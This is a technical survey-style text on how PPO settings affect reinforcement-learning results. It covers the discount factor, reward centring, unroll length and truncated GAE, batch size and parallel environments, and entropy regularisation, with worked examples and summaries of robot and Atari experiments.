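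A lower discount can also act as a regulariser, a restriction that stops a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several methods that train a critic by bootstrapping, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty to the loss. For intuition, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 changes the one-step surprise by −0.04V(sₜ₊₁), so each target falls by 4% of the critic's own estimate for the next state, which pulls large estimates towards zero. The benefit in their experiments depended strongly on how much data the learner had, which states the data covered and how quickly the process moved between them.

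Zhang and colleagues tested whether noise fully explained their robot results. In their standard PPO, the critic learned from full sums of later rewards, which are very noisy at γ = 1. They replaced these sums with one-step targets, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), which are much less noisy. At γ = 1 the change improved PPO on four robots, but discounts below 1 were still better.

They then gave the critic extra data by resetting the simulator to a state the robot had visited, trying more actions from there, and averaging the resulting targets. The extra data did little harm at γ = 0.99 but significantly reduced performance on four of six robots at γ = 1, which suggests that the critic was making poor predictions for states it had not trained on.

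Another experiment removed discounting and varied the horizon H, with the critic predicting the plain sum of the next H rewards. When the critic's network learned only the horizons up to H, the best H was usually less than 1,024 steps. When the network learned all 1,024 horizons regardless of H and the policy used the prediction for H, 1,024 was almost always among the best choices. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different horizons need different internal features, and that those for long horizons are harder to learn. If so, discounting has a benefit beyond reducing noise.

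The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from scores rather than from the features themselves. But the best horizon changed when only the network's other predictions were changed, and noise alone does not explain that. The robots' policies learned from one-step advantages rather than GAE, so the best γ for ordinary PPO may be different.

### Reward centring

A high γ also makes the critic's targets large. For a walker that runs forever at 4 points per step, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the value from 400 to 4,000. For the critic, this is like multiplying the rewards by ten, and it causes the same slow learning and unbalanced gradients. In a 1,000-step episode, the value at the start rises only to about 2,500.

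Most of this value is the same in every state. Naik and colleagues use a classical result to split the value of a state in a never-ending task into two parts:

V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + Ṽ(s)

Here r̄ is the policy's average reward per step, and Ṽ(s) is how much better or worse state s is than average. In their example, an agent moves round a loop of three states, A, B and C, and earns 3 points each time it goes from A to B, so r̄ = 1. At γ = 0.9 the values of A and B are 11.07 and 8.97. At γ = 0.99 they are 101.01 and 98.99. The difference stays close to 2, but at γ = 0.99 a 2% error in the critic's estimates is large enough to hide it.

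Reward centring subtracts a running estimate of r̄ from each reward, so the critic has to learn only Ṽ(s). The exact surprise does not change:

rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) = rₜ − r̄ + γṼ(sₜ₊₁) − Ṽ(sₜ)

Centring therefore does not change a perfect critic's advantages and helps only by making the critic easier to train. On a queue-management task with γ = 0.999, Q-learning learned values of about 1,434 without centring and 0.5 with it. Performance without centring fell at high values of γ, but with centring it kept improving as γ rose to 1.

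Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested larger problems, including never-ending versions of the standard robot tasks. Centring raised PPO's average reward by 8.5% across 15 robot tasks. With centring, adding a constant to every reward no longer hurt performance. A very high γ still hurt the algorithms they tested, though much less than without centring, so researchers who use centring still have to tune γ.

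Naik and colleagues warn that reward centring does not carry over directly to episodic tasks, where subtracting a constant from the rewards can change which policy is best. Value normalisation avoids this problem because it does not change the rewards.

### Frame skipping and time limits

The discount applies per decision, so how much it reduces the value of a reward one second away depends on how often the agent acts. With frame skipping, the agent chooses an action once and repeats it for d frames. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues describe the result as a new task with a discount of γᵈ per decision. If γ = 0.99 per frame and d = 4, the discount per decision is 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961.

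If the code applies 0.99 per decision rather than per frame, the effective horizon is 400 frames instead of 100. In an Atari game at 60 frames per second, that is 6.7 seconds instead of 1.7. Two papers can therefore both report γ = 0.99 even though their agents were trained with horizons that differ by a factor of four.

Repeating actions has a drawback, since the agent cannot react in between. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues define the "price of inertia" as the most that an agent can lose from a single unwanted repetition if it acts optimally afterwards. When this loss is small, the benefit of having fewer decisions to learn can outweigh it, and researchers have improved scores in some Atari games by skipping as many as 180 frames. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that skipping every other frame helped in two of five robot environments. They varied γ at random in the same experiment, so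 their best results with frame skipping did not have to rely on a discount chosen for a different frame rate.

How the code should handle a time limit also depends on whether the limit is part of the task. Suppose the walker is running steadily when its episode stops at step 1,000, and the critic values the next state at 400. If the code treats the stop like a fall, it sets the next value to 0 and the surprise is 4 + 0 − 400 = −396, although the walker did not fall. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the code should bootstrap from the critic's estimate, which makes the surprise 0.

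If the time limit is part of the task, the rewards after it are 0, but the agent can predict this only if it knows the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the time step to the state.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that handling the time limit correctly made no difference on their robot tasks, probably because the limit of 1,000 steps is so high. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error in the temporal-difference residual at the time limit has less than 5% of its weight 50 steps earlier, so it directly affects only a small part of a full episode. In a task with a limit of 50 steps, it would affect nearly every action.

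### The missing γᵗ

The discounted objective is J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], with t counted from the start of the episode. Its gradient weights each action by the rewards that come after it, because an action cannot affect earlier ones:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) (γᵗrₜ + γᵗ⁺¹rₜ₊₁ + …) ]

Taking γᵗ out of the bracket leaves the discounted return from step t. Subtracting V(sₜ) does not change the expectation, and turns that return into an estimate of the advantage Aₜ:

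∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Aₜ ]

PPO's code omits the γᵗ in front, as does the code of the seven other algorithms that Nota and Thomas checked. If the goal is the undiscounted sum of rewards, the omission changes nothing, because the factor would be 1ᵗ = 1. The only approximation is then the discount inside the advantage.

A practical reason to leave out the factor γ^t is that including it would waste most of the data. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.37 at step 100 and 0.007 at step 500. Over a 1,000-step episode, the weights add up to about 100, compared with 1,000 when the factor is left out.

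Nota and Thomas's proof that the update without γᵗ need not be a gradient uses a task with two decisions. In the first state the agent either continues or ends the episode, and in the second it either collects 1 point or gets nothing. Let p be the probability of continuing and q the probability of collecting the point, each controlled by its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂. The discounted objective is γpq. With p′ and q′ for the derivatives, the two updates are:

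- exact gradient: (γp′q, γpq′)
- without γᵗ: (γp′q, pq′)

The second pair is not the gradient of any smooth function when γ is below 1. If it were, differentiating its first entry by θ₂ would give the same result as differentiating its second entry by θ₁, but the results are γp′q′ and p′q′.

The proof removes the usual guarantee that gradient ascent will settle where the objective is flat, but it does not imply that the update fails. In this example both entries still push the policy towards the right choices, but in Nota and Thomas's other example the policy ends up as bad as possible. They also limit what the result implies for PPO. For a fixed batch of data, PPO's objective is an ordinary function with an ordinary gradient. The difficulty arises because each new policy collects different data.

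Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of omitting γᵗ by putting it back into PPO and comparing this exact version with ordinary PPO on 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. They scored both by discounted return, which should favour the exact version, but ordinary PPO still scored higher on eight. They suspected that the late steps helped by training the network's features, even if those steps hardly counted towards the score. To test this, they added a second policy output that shared the network's lower layers and learned from the late steps. The output that controlled the robot still used the exact weights. This change improved on the exact version in all eight cases and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five of them.

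They then changed the tasks so that the reward switched sign once γᵗ fell below 0.05, which takes about 59 steps at γ = 0.95. Behaviour that was rewarded early in an episode was now penalised later, and ordinary PPO lost by a large margin in 10 of the 12 cases. Leaving out γᵗ therefore helps when behaviour that is good late in an episode is also good early on. This holds for a running walker, but it might not hold for a task with distinct phases.

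Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, explain more formally why omitting γᵗ often does little harm. They show that when every state has its own policy parameters and can be a starting state, updates without γᵗ still converge to the best discounted return, sometimes faster than exact updates. This guarantee does not cover neural networks, because they share parameters across states. The failure that Nota and Thomas constructed also relies on such sharing.

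For more general policies, Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two update directions shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. The gap also depends on the task. In a full walker episode at γ = 0.99, the exact gradient puts 90% of its weight on the first 229 steps, while PPO puts 23% there. This difference matters little if the walker's states at step 500 resemble those at step 100. In the paper's neural-network experiments on three small tasks, the versions with and without γᵗ became more alike as γ approached 1. At lower γ, the version without γᵗ often learned faster, though not always.

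### Choosing γ

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on γ, and they rank it among the most important settings. They recommend starting with 0.99, which did reasonably well on all five robots, and tuning γ for each environment.

Later results support the advice to tune γ, but whether a higher value helps depends on the task. Wan and colleagues compared γ = 0.99 with 0.999 on never-ending versions of the same five robot tasks, in which the robot reset after a fall or flip and received a 10-point penalty. They measured the average reward per step above that of a random policy. With γ = 0.999, PPO's result was 17% lower on HalfCheetah, 37% lower on Walker2d and 42% lower on Humanoid. The score weighted all rewards equally, so the higher γ should have matched it more closely, but it also made learning harder, which outweighed this advantage. On a swimming robot that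 never reset, the higher γ raised PPO's result by 68%.

The choice of γ hardly matters in some tasks. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) compared PPO with γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 on several classic environments and found only minor differences, with 0.99 performing better on HalfCheetah. A researcher who tested γ only on the simpler tasks could wrongly conclude that it needs no tuning elsewhere.

The best discount can also depend on how long training lasts. *Adaptive Grid Refinement for Optimal Feedback Control* (Golpashin, Clark and Conway, 2026) trained PPO to add and remove points in a grid for numerical calculations, in episodes of 32 steps. The default discount was 0.99, which gives the last reward 73% of its full weight at the first step. A discount of 0.9 reduces that weight to 4%, but it achieved the highest average reward. However, training at 0.9 was unstable, and agents trained with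 the lower discounts showed signs of losing what they had learned. A comparison that stopped early would therefore favour the lower discounts more than one that ran to the end.

Nguyen and colleagues tried five discounts from 0.9 to 1 and found that the best choice depended on the rewards. With two of their reward designs, higher discounts consistently improved the results at 100 bits and above, which they attribute to the longer planning horizon. When they shifted the rewards by a constant, higher discounts tended to make the agents' solutions slower. A constant shift of b can change the values by up to b/(1 − γ), so a high discount magnifies the effect of the shift, which may explain why the trend reversed.

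## Unroll length

The discount factor determines how far ahead rewards count in PPO's training objective, while the unroll length K limits how many of those rewards an advantage estimate can include before the critic's prediction replaces the rest. With γ = 0.99 and K = 8, for example, the effective horizon is 100 steps, but each estimate includes at most eight actual rewards.

K also differs from the episode length and the batch size. An unroll of 8 steps covers less than 1% of a full walker episode, while an unroll of 2,048 steps always contains at least one whole episode. The batch combines the unrolls from all N environments, so 8 environments with 128 steps each and 128 environments with 8 steps each both give a batch of 1,024 steps.

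### Where the GAE sum stops

Suppose m steps of the unroll remain, including the current one. PPO then estimates the advantage as

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + … + (γλ)ᵐ⁻¹δₜ₊ₘ₋₁

The last term contains the critic's value for the state where the unroll stops. A longer unroll would have added (γλ)ᵐδₜ₊ₘ and later terms, which sum to (γλ)ᵐ times the full GAE estimate for that state. Song, Jin and colleagues (2023) derive this relation in *Partial Advantage Estimator for Proximal Policy Optimization* and point out that the gap between the truncated and full estimates grows exponentially towards the end of the unroll.

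At the first step m equals K, so (γλ)ᴷ is the share of GAE's total weight that falls outside the unroll. The table gives this share for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, assuming the unroll stops mid-episode.

| K | Missing share, first step | Missing share, average over the unroll | Steps that miss more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 8 of 8 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 11 of 20 |
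| 128 | 0.0004 | 0.12 | 11 of 128 |
| 2,048 | about 0 | 0.01 | 11 of 2,048 |

The advantage estimate at the last step of an unroll includes only one TD error, so it misses 94% of the weight in the untruncated sum, regardless of K. In a short unroll, almost every step is close enough to the end to lose much of this weight. Increasing K beyond 128 gains little, because λ already gives distant TD errors almost no weight.

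The missing terms do no harm if the critic is accurate, because their expected value is then zero. But suppose the walker makes a bad movement that causes a stumble ten steps later, and the critic's value drops only when the stumble happens. The surprise of −99 then has a weight of 0.54, so it lowers the estimate for the bad movement by about 54. If the unroll stops after five steps, that estimate doesn't change, and the surprise lowers the estimates only for actions in a later unroll.

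The critic can correct this over time. Its targets include the advantage estimates, so targets fall first for the states just before the stumble, then in later iterations for the states before those. This takes longer with short unrolls, because a target contains no rewards more than K steps away. The network may speed it up by generalising between similar states.

### Two ways to treat the last steps

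Song and colleagues' remedy is to train only on the early part of each unroll and carry the remaining steps over to the next one. The old policy chose the actions in the carried-over steps, so part of each batch is slightly out of date. They tested the method with 64 environments on simulated robots and on μRTS, a simplified strategy game. They ran each setting with three random seeds and compared scores after equal training time.

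On the four-legged Ant robot, using a smaller part of each 512-step unroll improved the results. This also reduced the data per update, so more frequent updates may explain some of the gain. A more controlled comparison always used the first 64 steps and varied only the unroll length. Longer unrolls helped there too, which is consistent with truncation hurting performance. The best combination was still an intermediate one, because estimates with more terms are also noisier.

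Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, criticise truncated GAE for a different reason. Let Â⁽ʲ⁾ be the estimate that adds up j actual rewards before using the critic:

Â⁽ʲ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γʲ⁻¹rₜ₊ⱼ₋₁ + γʲV(sₜ₊ⱼ) − V(sₜ)

Full GAE is an average of all these estimates with the weights 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on. When only m steps remain, estimates with more than m rewards don't exist, and truncated GAE gives all their weight to the longest one available:

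Âₜ = (1 − λ)(Â⁽¹⁾ + λÂ⁽²⁾ + … + λᵐ⁻²Â⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾) + λᵐ⁻¹Â⁽ᵐ⁾

Döring and colleagues call this "tail-mass collapse". With λ = 0.95 and five steps left, Â⁽⁵⁾ gets 81% of the weight, compared with 4% in full GAE. Their correction divides the usual weights by 1 − λᵐ, so that the weights of the available estimates add up to 1. In the same example the five weights then decline gently from 22% to 18%. In code, the correction is one extra factor in the usual backward calculation:

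Âₜ = δₜ + γλ × (1 − λᵐ⁻¹)/(1 − λᵐ) × Âₜ₊₁

The two remedies change the critic's influence in opposite directions. Song and colleagues find that the truncated estimate relies too much on the critic, compared with an estimate from a longer trajectory. Döring and colleagues compare the truncated estimate with one that spreads weight evenly over the available estimates, and find that it relies too heavily on the noisiest of them. Their correction reduces noise by giving the critic more influence, so it could make the estimate worse when unrolls are short and the critic is poor.

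The experiments with the correction instead deal with the end of an episode. On LunarLander, where the last actions before touchdown matter most, the researchers changed only the advantage estimator in a standard PPO implementation and ran 20 seeds. The version that adjusted its weights to the actual end of each episode learned much faster than truncated GAE. A version that adjusted them only to the 1,000-step limit performed about the same as truncated GAE. This is good evidence that the correction helps on tasks where the ending is important, but it does not show that the correction helps with short unrolls.

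### What else changes with K

Because the batch contains N × K transitions, changing K also changes either N or the batch size. The table shows the effects of raising K from 128 to 256, starting from a baseline of 8 environments and one million total steps.

| Held fixed | What changes | Batch | Updates | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N and total steps | Larger batch, fewer updates | 1,024 → 2,048 | 976 → 488 | 1 million |
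| Batch and total steps | Fewer environments (8 → 4) | 1,024 | 976 | 1 million |
| N and number of updates | Larger batch, more data overall | 1,024 → 2,048 | 976 | 1 million → 2 million |

If the batch grows, the researcher must also choose between larger minibatches and more of them. Larger minibatches make each gradient less noisy, while more minibatches mean more gradient steps before the next batch. If N shrinks instead, the batch contains longer stretches from fewer episodes, and neighbouring steps tend to resemble each other. A better score with a larger K could therefore come from less bootstrapping, a less noisy batch, or more training data.

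### Shorter unrolls from more environments

Andrychowicz and colleagues set the number of transitions per iteration separately from the number of environments, N, so adding environments shortened every unroll. Unrolls were only 8 steps long even in their base configuration. As they added environments, performance fell sharply on some of the five robots. They think shorter unrolls and earlier bootstrapping probably caused the drop. The number of transitions per iteration also had a considerable effect, and they recommend tuning it.

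Synchronised episodes could also have contributed. If all environments start together, each batch of short unrolls covers only one phase of the episode, and the next batch covers the phase after it. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) describe this repeating shift in the data and avoid it by starting environments at different points in the episode. The effect should be strongest on tasks such as HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early from a fall, so environments that start together would stay synchronised for the whole run.

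Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained PPO on ten Atari games for 100 million steps, with five seeds per setting. One version used 8 environments with 128 steps each, and the other 128 environments with 8 steps each. Both had batches of 1,024, so the number of updates was the same. The version with more environments scored higher, even though all its advantage estimates came from unrolls of only 8 steps. It also visited a wider range of states, which the researchers consider the main reason it scored higher.

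They then enlarged the batch by increasing either N or K. Both helped, but increasing N helped more. They saw the same tendency on two games with procedurally generated levels and three simulated robot tasks. More environments also made it safer to reuse data. Making eight passes over each batch instead of four lowered the scores, but doubling the number of environments fully made up for the loss.

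Mayor and colleagues also doubled K under several discount factors and found that the gain persisted. However, the default γ is 0.99 in their table of settings but 0.95 in the caption of this comparison, so readers cannot be sure which runs used the default.

Lim and Yoo compared longer unrolls with more environments at equal batch size. They used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a policy-gradient method that maximises reward while trying to keep a separate cost below a limit. A simulated point robot and car had to reach goals without entering hazards, in episodes of 1,000 steps. They started with 2,000 environments and 10-step unrolls, which gave a batch of 20,000. They then enlarged the batch to 40,000 and 80,000, either by lengthening the unrolls to 20 and 40 steps or by using 4,000 and 8,000 environments.

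Each setting was run with and without a safety margin, which sets the algorithm's target cost somewhat below the limit. The table gives the reward at the end of training, averaged over eight seeds.

| Task and batch | No margin, longer unrolls | No margin, more environments | Margin, longer unrolls | Margin, more environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 40,000 | 17.96 | 17.28 | 13.96 | 13.42 |
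| Point, 80,000 | 20.46 | 21.23 | 16.43 | 18.83 |
| Car, 40,000 | 29.11 | 27.57 | 22.29 | 24.38 |
| Car, 80,000 | 32.55 | 32.17 | 26.76 | 29.57 |

With the margin, more environments gave a higher reward in three of the four comparisons. Lim and Yoo attribute this to how they calculate the margin, which shrinks as the number of independent environments grows. The costs support their explanation. With the margin, runs with longer unrolls ended at costs of 15 to 17, well below the limit of 25, while runs with more environments ended at 18 to 21 and gave up less reward for safety.

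PPO has no such margin, so the results without it are the better guide to PPO. They show little difference between the two methods. Longer unrolls were slightly ahead in three of four comparisons, but all these differences are small relative to the variation between seeds. Even the longest unrolls relied heavily on the critic. The experiments used λ = 1, so the critic's value at the end of a K-step unroll has a weight of γᴷ in the estimate for the first step, which is 0.90 for 10 steps and 0.67 for 40.

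Every setting in this comparison had 500 updates, so larger batches also meant more training data, from 10 million steps up to 40 million. The improvement with larger batches therefore reflects both the extra data and the batch size itself.

### Outer step size

Beukman and colleagues studied the effect of larger batches in PPO. They treat each PPO cycle, from collecting a batch to finishing the updates on it, as one step of an outer optimisation process. The size of that step is how far the policy moves between batches, which depends on how strongly PPO keeps the policy close to earlier versions and how many passes it makes over the data. The batch size determines how noisy each step is.

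If the outer steps are too large for the noise, the policy keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it. An agent could therefore stop improving while its policy is still changing a great deal. Beukman and colleagues observed this on a walking task with 512 different simulated bodies. They used a variant of PPO whose clipping compares the current policy with a moving average of recent policies, so an older average constrains the policy more.

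When the average was 8 minibatches old, performance levelled off early despite large policy changes. When it was 4,096 minibatches old, learning was too slow for the training budget. The researchers also took an agent that had stopped improving with an average age of 16 and continued training it at 256. It started learning again and caught up with agents trained at 256 from the beginning. Switching from 256 to 16 made performance fall. Since the same network resumed learning after one setting changed, the plateau was not caused by the network losing its ability to learn. Tuning the learning rate did not remove the plateau.

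Döring and colleagues give another reason to limit this movement. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the error in PPO's update direction grows at most in proportion to the distance between the current parameters and those used to collect the data. The proof uses exact gradients, and the constants in the bound are too large to suggest a practical step size.

Adding environments helps by giving each update more data, which reduces noise, and by reducing the number of updates in a fixed budget, so the policy moves less per environment step. This smaller movement slows learning at first. Beukman and colleagues found that the best outer step size became smaller as the training budget grew from 100 million to 10 billion steps. A short comparison can therefore favour a small batch that would do worse in a longer one.

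They recommend keeping the minibatch size and learning rate fixed as N grows, and taking more gradient steps on each batch. They tested this on five difficult robot-hand and robot-arm tasks from an earlier study, which had used 24,576 environments and minibatches of 98,304. Reducing the minibatches to 16,384 improved both PPO and SAPG, the method the earlier study had proposed. It also narrowed the gap between them, so part of SAPG's apparent advantage had come from a minibatch size that hurt PPO more.

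Their largest experiment used Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated two-dimensional physics tasks. With about 2,000 environments, PPO stopped improving before 10 billion steps and later got worse. With more than a million environments on 128 GPUs, it kept improving up to a trillion steps. To save time, these runs departed from the recommendation by using 32 times as many minibatches, each 16 times as large, with a learning rate four times as high.

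These experiments varied N and kept K fixed, so they provide evidence about the amount of data per update but very little about unroll length. Longer unrolls would also add data, but consecutive steps from one environment are less varied than steps from separate ones. The analysis also covers only tasks with frequent rewards.

### Why the advice differs

Training length probably explains much of the conflict between the results of Andrychowicz et al. and Mayor et al. At the base batch size of 2,048, the robot runs had only 488 or 976 updates, and the score averaged performance over all of training. The critic was therefore inaccurate for much of the scored period. The Atari runs had almost 98,000 updates, which gave the critic far more time to learn to estimate the rewards after the end of each unroll reliably. Atari's clipped rewards also keep the critic's targets small. Neither study tested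 this explanation, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

The value of an additional environment also depends on how much its data differ from the other environments' data. In Kinetix, nearly every environment contains a different task, so a larger N adds variety as well as more data. Robots that all start in almost the same pose and move through the episode together add much less variety.

Which unroll length does better also depends on whether runs are compared after the same number of environment steps or the same amount of time. Lim and Yoo found that, for the same number of steps, ordinary training with full-episode unrolls generally reached higher rewards than short unrolls from thousands of environments. For the same amount of time, the short unrolls did better because the hardware could simulate so many environments at once. Andrychowicz and colleagues likewise recommend many environments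 for speed, but warn that the agent may then learn less from each step.

None of these four studies separates the effect of truncation from the effects of batch size and variety. A direct test would collect the same long unrolls in every run and change only the number of steps after which the GAE sum stops.

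## Entropy regularisation and the joint effect of the four settings

The entropy coefficient τ sets how strongly PPO encourages the policy to stay random. The same τ can be negligible in one implementation and dominate training in another, because its effect depends on the size of the rewards and advantages. The discount factor and the unroll length also influence the effect of τ, though less directly.

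### Policy entropy

For a policy that chooses among separate actions, the entropy in state s is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

The policy's entropy is 0 if it always picks the same action and ln n if all n actions are equally likely. With two actions, the entropy is 0.69 if both are equally likely and 0.33 if their probabilities are 90% and 10%.

The walker draws each torque from a normal distribution. If wᵢ is the standard deviation, or width, of the i-th distribution, the entropy is

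H = Σᵢ (ln wᵢ + ½ ln(2πe))

A torque drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 contributes 1.42 nats to the policy's entropy, and each halving of the standard deviation subtracts 0.69. The entropy doesn't depend on the mean, so the entropy bonus widens the distribution but does not directly shift its mean.

Robots limit their torques to a fixed range, so the code has to fit each sampled action into that range. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* compared measuring entropy before and after this step. It trained PPO to control a simulated skeleton with 80 leg muscles, using the tanh function to keep each command within its limits. With τ = 0.001, 71% of the muscle commands were within 5% of a limit when entropy was measured before tanh, and 19% were when it was measured after. Without an entropy bonus, the figure was 30%.

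Near a limit, tanh squeezes a wide range of samples into almost the same command, which lowers the entropy of the commands. An entropy bonus measured after tanh therefore pulls the centres of the distributions inwards. The common convention is to measure entropy before tanh, but the Brax library measures it afterwards. As a result, two papers can both report τ = 0.001 while using bonuses that push the robot in opposite directions.

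### Entropy in the loss and entropy in the reward

PPO usually adds the entropy bonus τH to its training objective for the states in the batch. Maximum-entropy methods add it to the reward at every step, so the agent maximises future entropy as well as reward. The best known of these methods is soft actor-critic (SAC), which also learns from stored past transitions. Liu, Gu and Liu (2020), in *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization*, show that the policy's loss has the same form in both cases, but the value estimates include future entropy only if entropy is part of the reward.

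For example, an agent can take a wide road on which ten actions are equally good at every step, or a narrow ridge on which only one action is safe. Both routes give the same reward. With the bonus in the loss, the value estimates for the two routes are equal. With entropy in the reward, the agent receives up to ln 10 ≈ 2.3 units of entropy per step on the road. At τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this raises the road's value by up to 2.3 points over the effective horizon, so the agent prefers the road.

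Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, observed this behaviour in a grid with a cliff. As they raised the weight on entropy, the agent's most likely path moved further from the edge and took longer to reach the target. They regard this as an advantage because the policy is more robust to random errors in its actions. The same policy would score lower on a benchmark that measures only the time to the target.

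Liu and colleagues also moved the entropy bonus into PPO's reward on the Atari game Breakout, keeping the default settings. Their version reached the full score of 864 in every episode, while ordinary PPO did not. The bonus may have helped by rewarding the agent for staying alive. Breakout has four actions, so at the default τ of 0.01 the agent earns up to 0.014 per step, or 1.4 over 100 steps, which is more than the clipped reward of 1 for hitting a brick. One game is not enough to show that the change helps in general, but the result shows that "PPO with τ = 0.01" can describe two quite different algorithms.

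### Why only the ratio c/τ matters

Take a state with two actions whose expected returns differ by ΔQ in the environment's original units. Let p be the probability of the better action, and let c be the constant that multiplies the rewards. The part of the objective that depends on p is

cΔQ·p + τ[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

Its derivative is cΔQ − τ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when

ln(p/(1 − p)) = cΔQ/τ

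The left-hand side is the log-odds of the better action. The reward scale and the entropy coefficient appear only as the ratio c/τ, so multiplying both by ten changes nothing. Here are some values for ΔQ = 0.1:

| c | τ | Log-odds | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

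Dividing the rewards by ten without changing τ turns a nearly deterministic policy into one that picks the worse action 27% of the time.

With more actions, the same calculation gives each action a probability proportional to exp(cQ/τ). *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) derives this policy for SAC, where Q also includes future entropy. It calls τ the temperature and describes the reward scale as its reciprocal. Multiplying the rewards by a constant therefore changes which policy is best when there is an entropy term.

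Continuous actions follow a similar rule. If the return falls by ½k(a − a*)² as a torque a moves away from its best value a*, a distribution centred on a* with width w loses ½ckw² on average. Balancing this loss against the bonus τ ln w gives

w = √(τ/(ck))

Dividing the rewards by 100 therefore makes the distribution ten times as wide. If a torque hardly affects the return, k is close to 0 and almost nothing stops its distribution from widening.

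These formulas describe where training would settle if it ran long enough and every state had its own policy parameters, but a real run may stop well before that point. The effect on the score also depends on how researchers evaluate the policy. In the example above, sampling from a policy with p = 0.73 lowers the expected score by 0.027 points per decision, while always taking the most probable action doesn't lower it at all. Andrychowicz and colleagues sampled when they evaluated their robots, so any remaining randomness lowered the score.

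Too much entropy is most harmful in tasks that need a long series of correct actions. Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, trained A2C agents in a maze with a danger zone where three of the five actions end the episode. Their method repeatedly creates new rewards just beyond the places the agent already reaches. More entropy helped the agents cover the maze faster up to a point, beyond which they stopped learning to reach distant rewards. Meier and Mujika solved this with a small entropy bonus in most states and a larger one only where the agent was already collecting reward.

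In Haarnoja and colleagues' method, the researcher sets a target for the policy's average entropy instead of choosing τ by hand. The algorithm raises τ when entropy is below the target and lowers it when entropy is above. In the two-action example, the target fixes p, so if the rewards become ten times smaller, τ eventually does too. With this method, SAC used the same settings on all their simulated benchmarks, and a physical four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours. Liu and colleagues suggest the same approach for PPO, though the researcher still has to choose the target.

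### What advantage normalisation changes

Let D be the standard deviation of a batch's advantages in the environment's original units. When the code normalises advantages, c cancels and the log-odds become

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ΔQ/(τD)

The bonus now has a weight of τD in reward units. With ΔQ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the better action has a probability of 0.99995 if D is 1 and 0.73 if D is 10.

D can also change during training, as the policy and the critic change. A constant τ then acts like an unintended schedule, with the bonus shrinking if D falls and growing if D rises.

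Reward scale and noise both affect D, but a researcher would want to remove only the effect of scale. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions the claim that normalising advantages makes it easier to find one τ for many environments. This is plausible when the environments differ mainly in the size of their rewards. But if two environments have the same ΔQ and one has much noisier rewards, normalisation gives the entropy bonus more weight in the noisier one.

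*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that advantage normalisation can hide problems with the reward scale, and advises researchers to inspect raw rewards, returns, value predictions and advantages separately. The policy loss can look normal while the critic still fits poorly to targets in the thousands.

### Evidence that entropy helps

The usual argument for the bonus is that a random policy explores more and so finds better data. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) tested whether the bonus has another benefit. Their agent started in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with a small reward in a second corner and a larger reward in a third. They calculated the gradient exactly from the rules of the grid, so the bonus could not help by finding better data.

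About 25% of the random starting policies still ended up at the smaller reward. When the researchers added entropy to the reward and reduced its weight during training, none did. Without entropy, the objective was almost flat around the poorer solution, and a valley of worse policies separated it from the better one. Adding entropy created many directions out of the poorer solution that increased the objective.

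They then trained simulated robots with a simpler policy-gradient method and set the width of the action distribution directly. Policies with wider distributions learned faster on Hopper and Walker, and in some environments the wider distributions made the objective smoother and allowed higher learning rates. The effect varied between environments. These experiments support the mechanism, but they give little guidance on which τ to choose because they used neither an entropy bonus nor PPO.

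Theory also suggests that entropy speeds up optimisation. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) summarises results for policies with separate parameters in every state. The remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of updates t when entropy is included, but only in proportion to 1/t without it. However, training with entropy converges to the best policy for reward plus entropy, which is still partly random. This is a good reason to reduce τ over time, as Ahmed and colleagues did in the grid.

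Andrychowicz and colleagues found much less benefit on their five robots. They sampled 4,000 combinations of settings per robot and compared no regulariser, a penalty or bonus with a fixed weight, and a constraint whose weight adjusts during training. The fixed entropy coefficients ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003. No regulariser helped significantly except on HalfCheetah, where all the constraints helped and the entropy constraint helped most. They suggest that PPO's clipping and a carefully chosen initial policy already provide most of the benefit of a regulariser.

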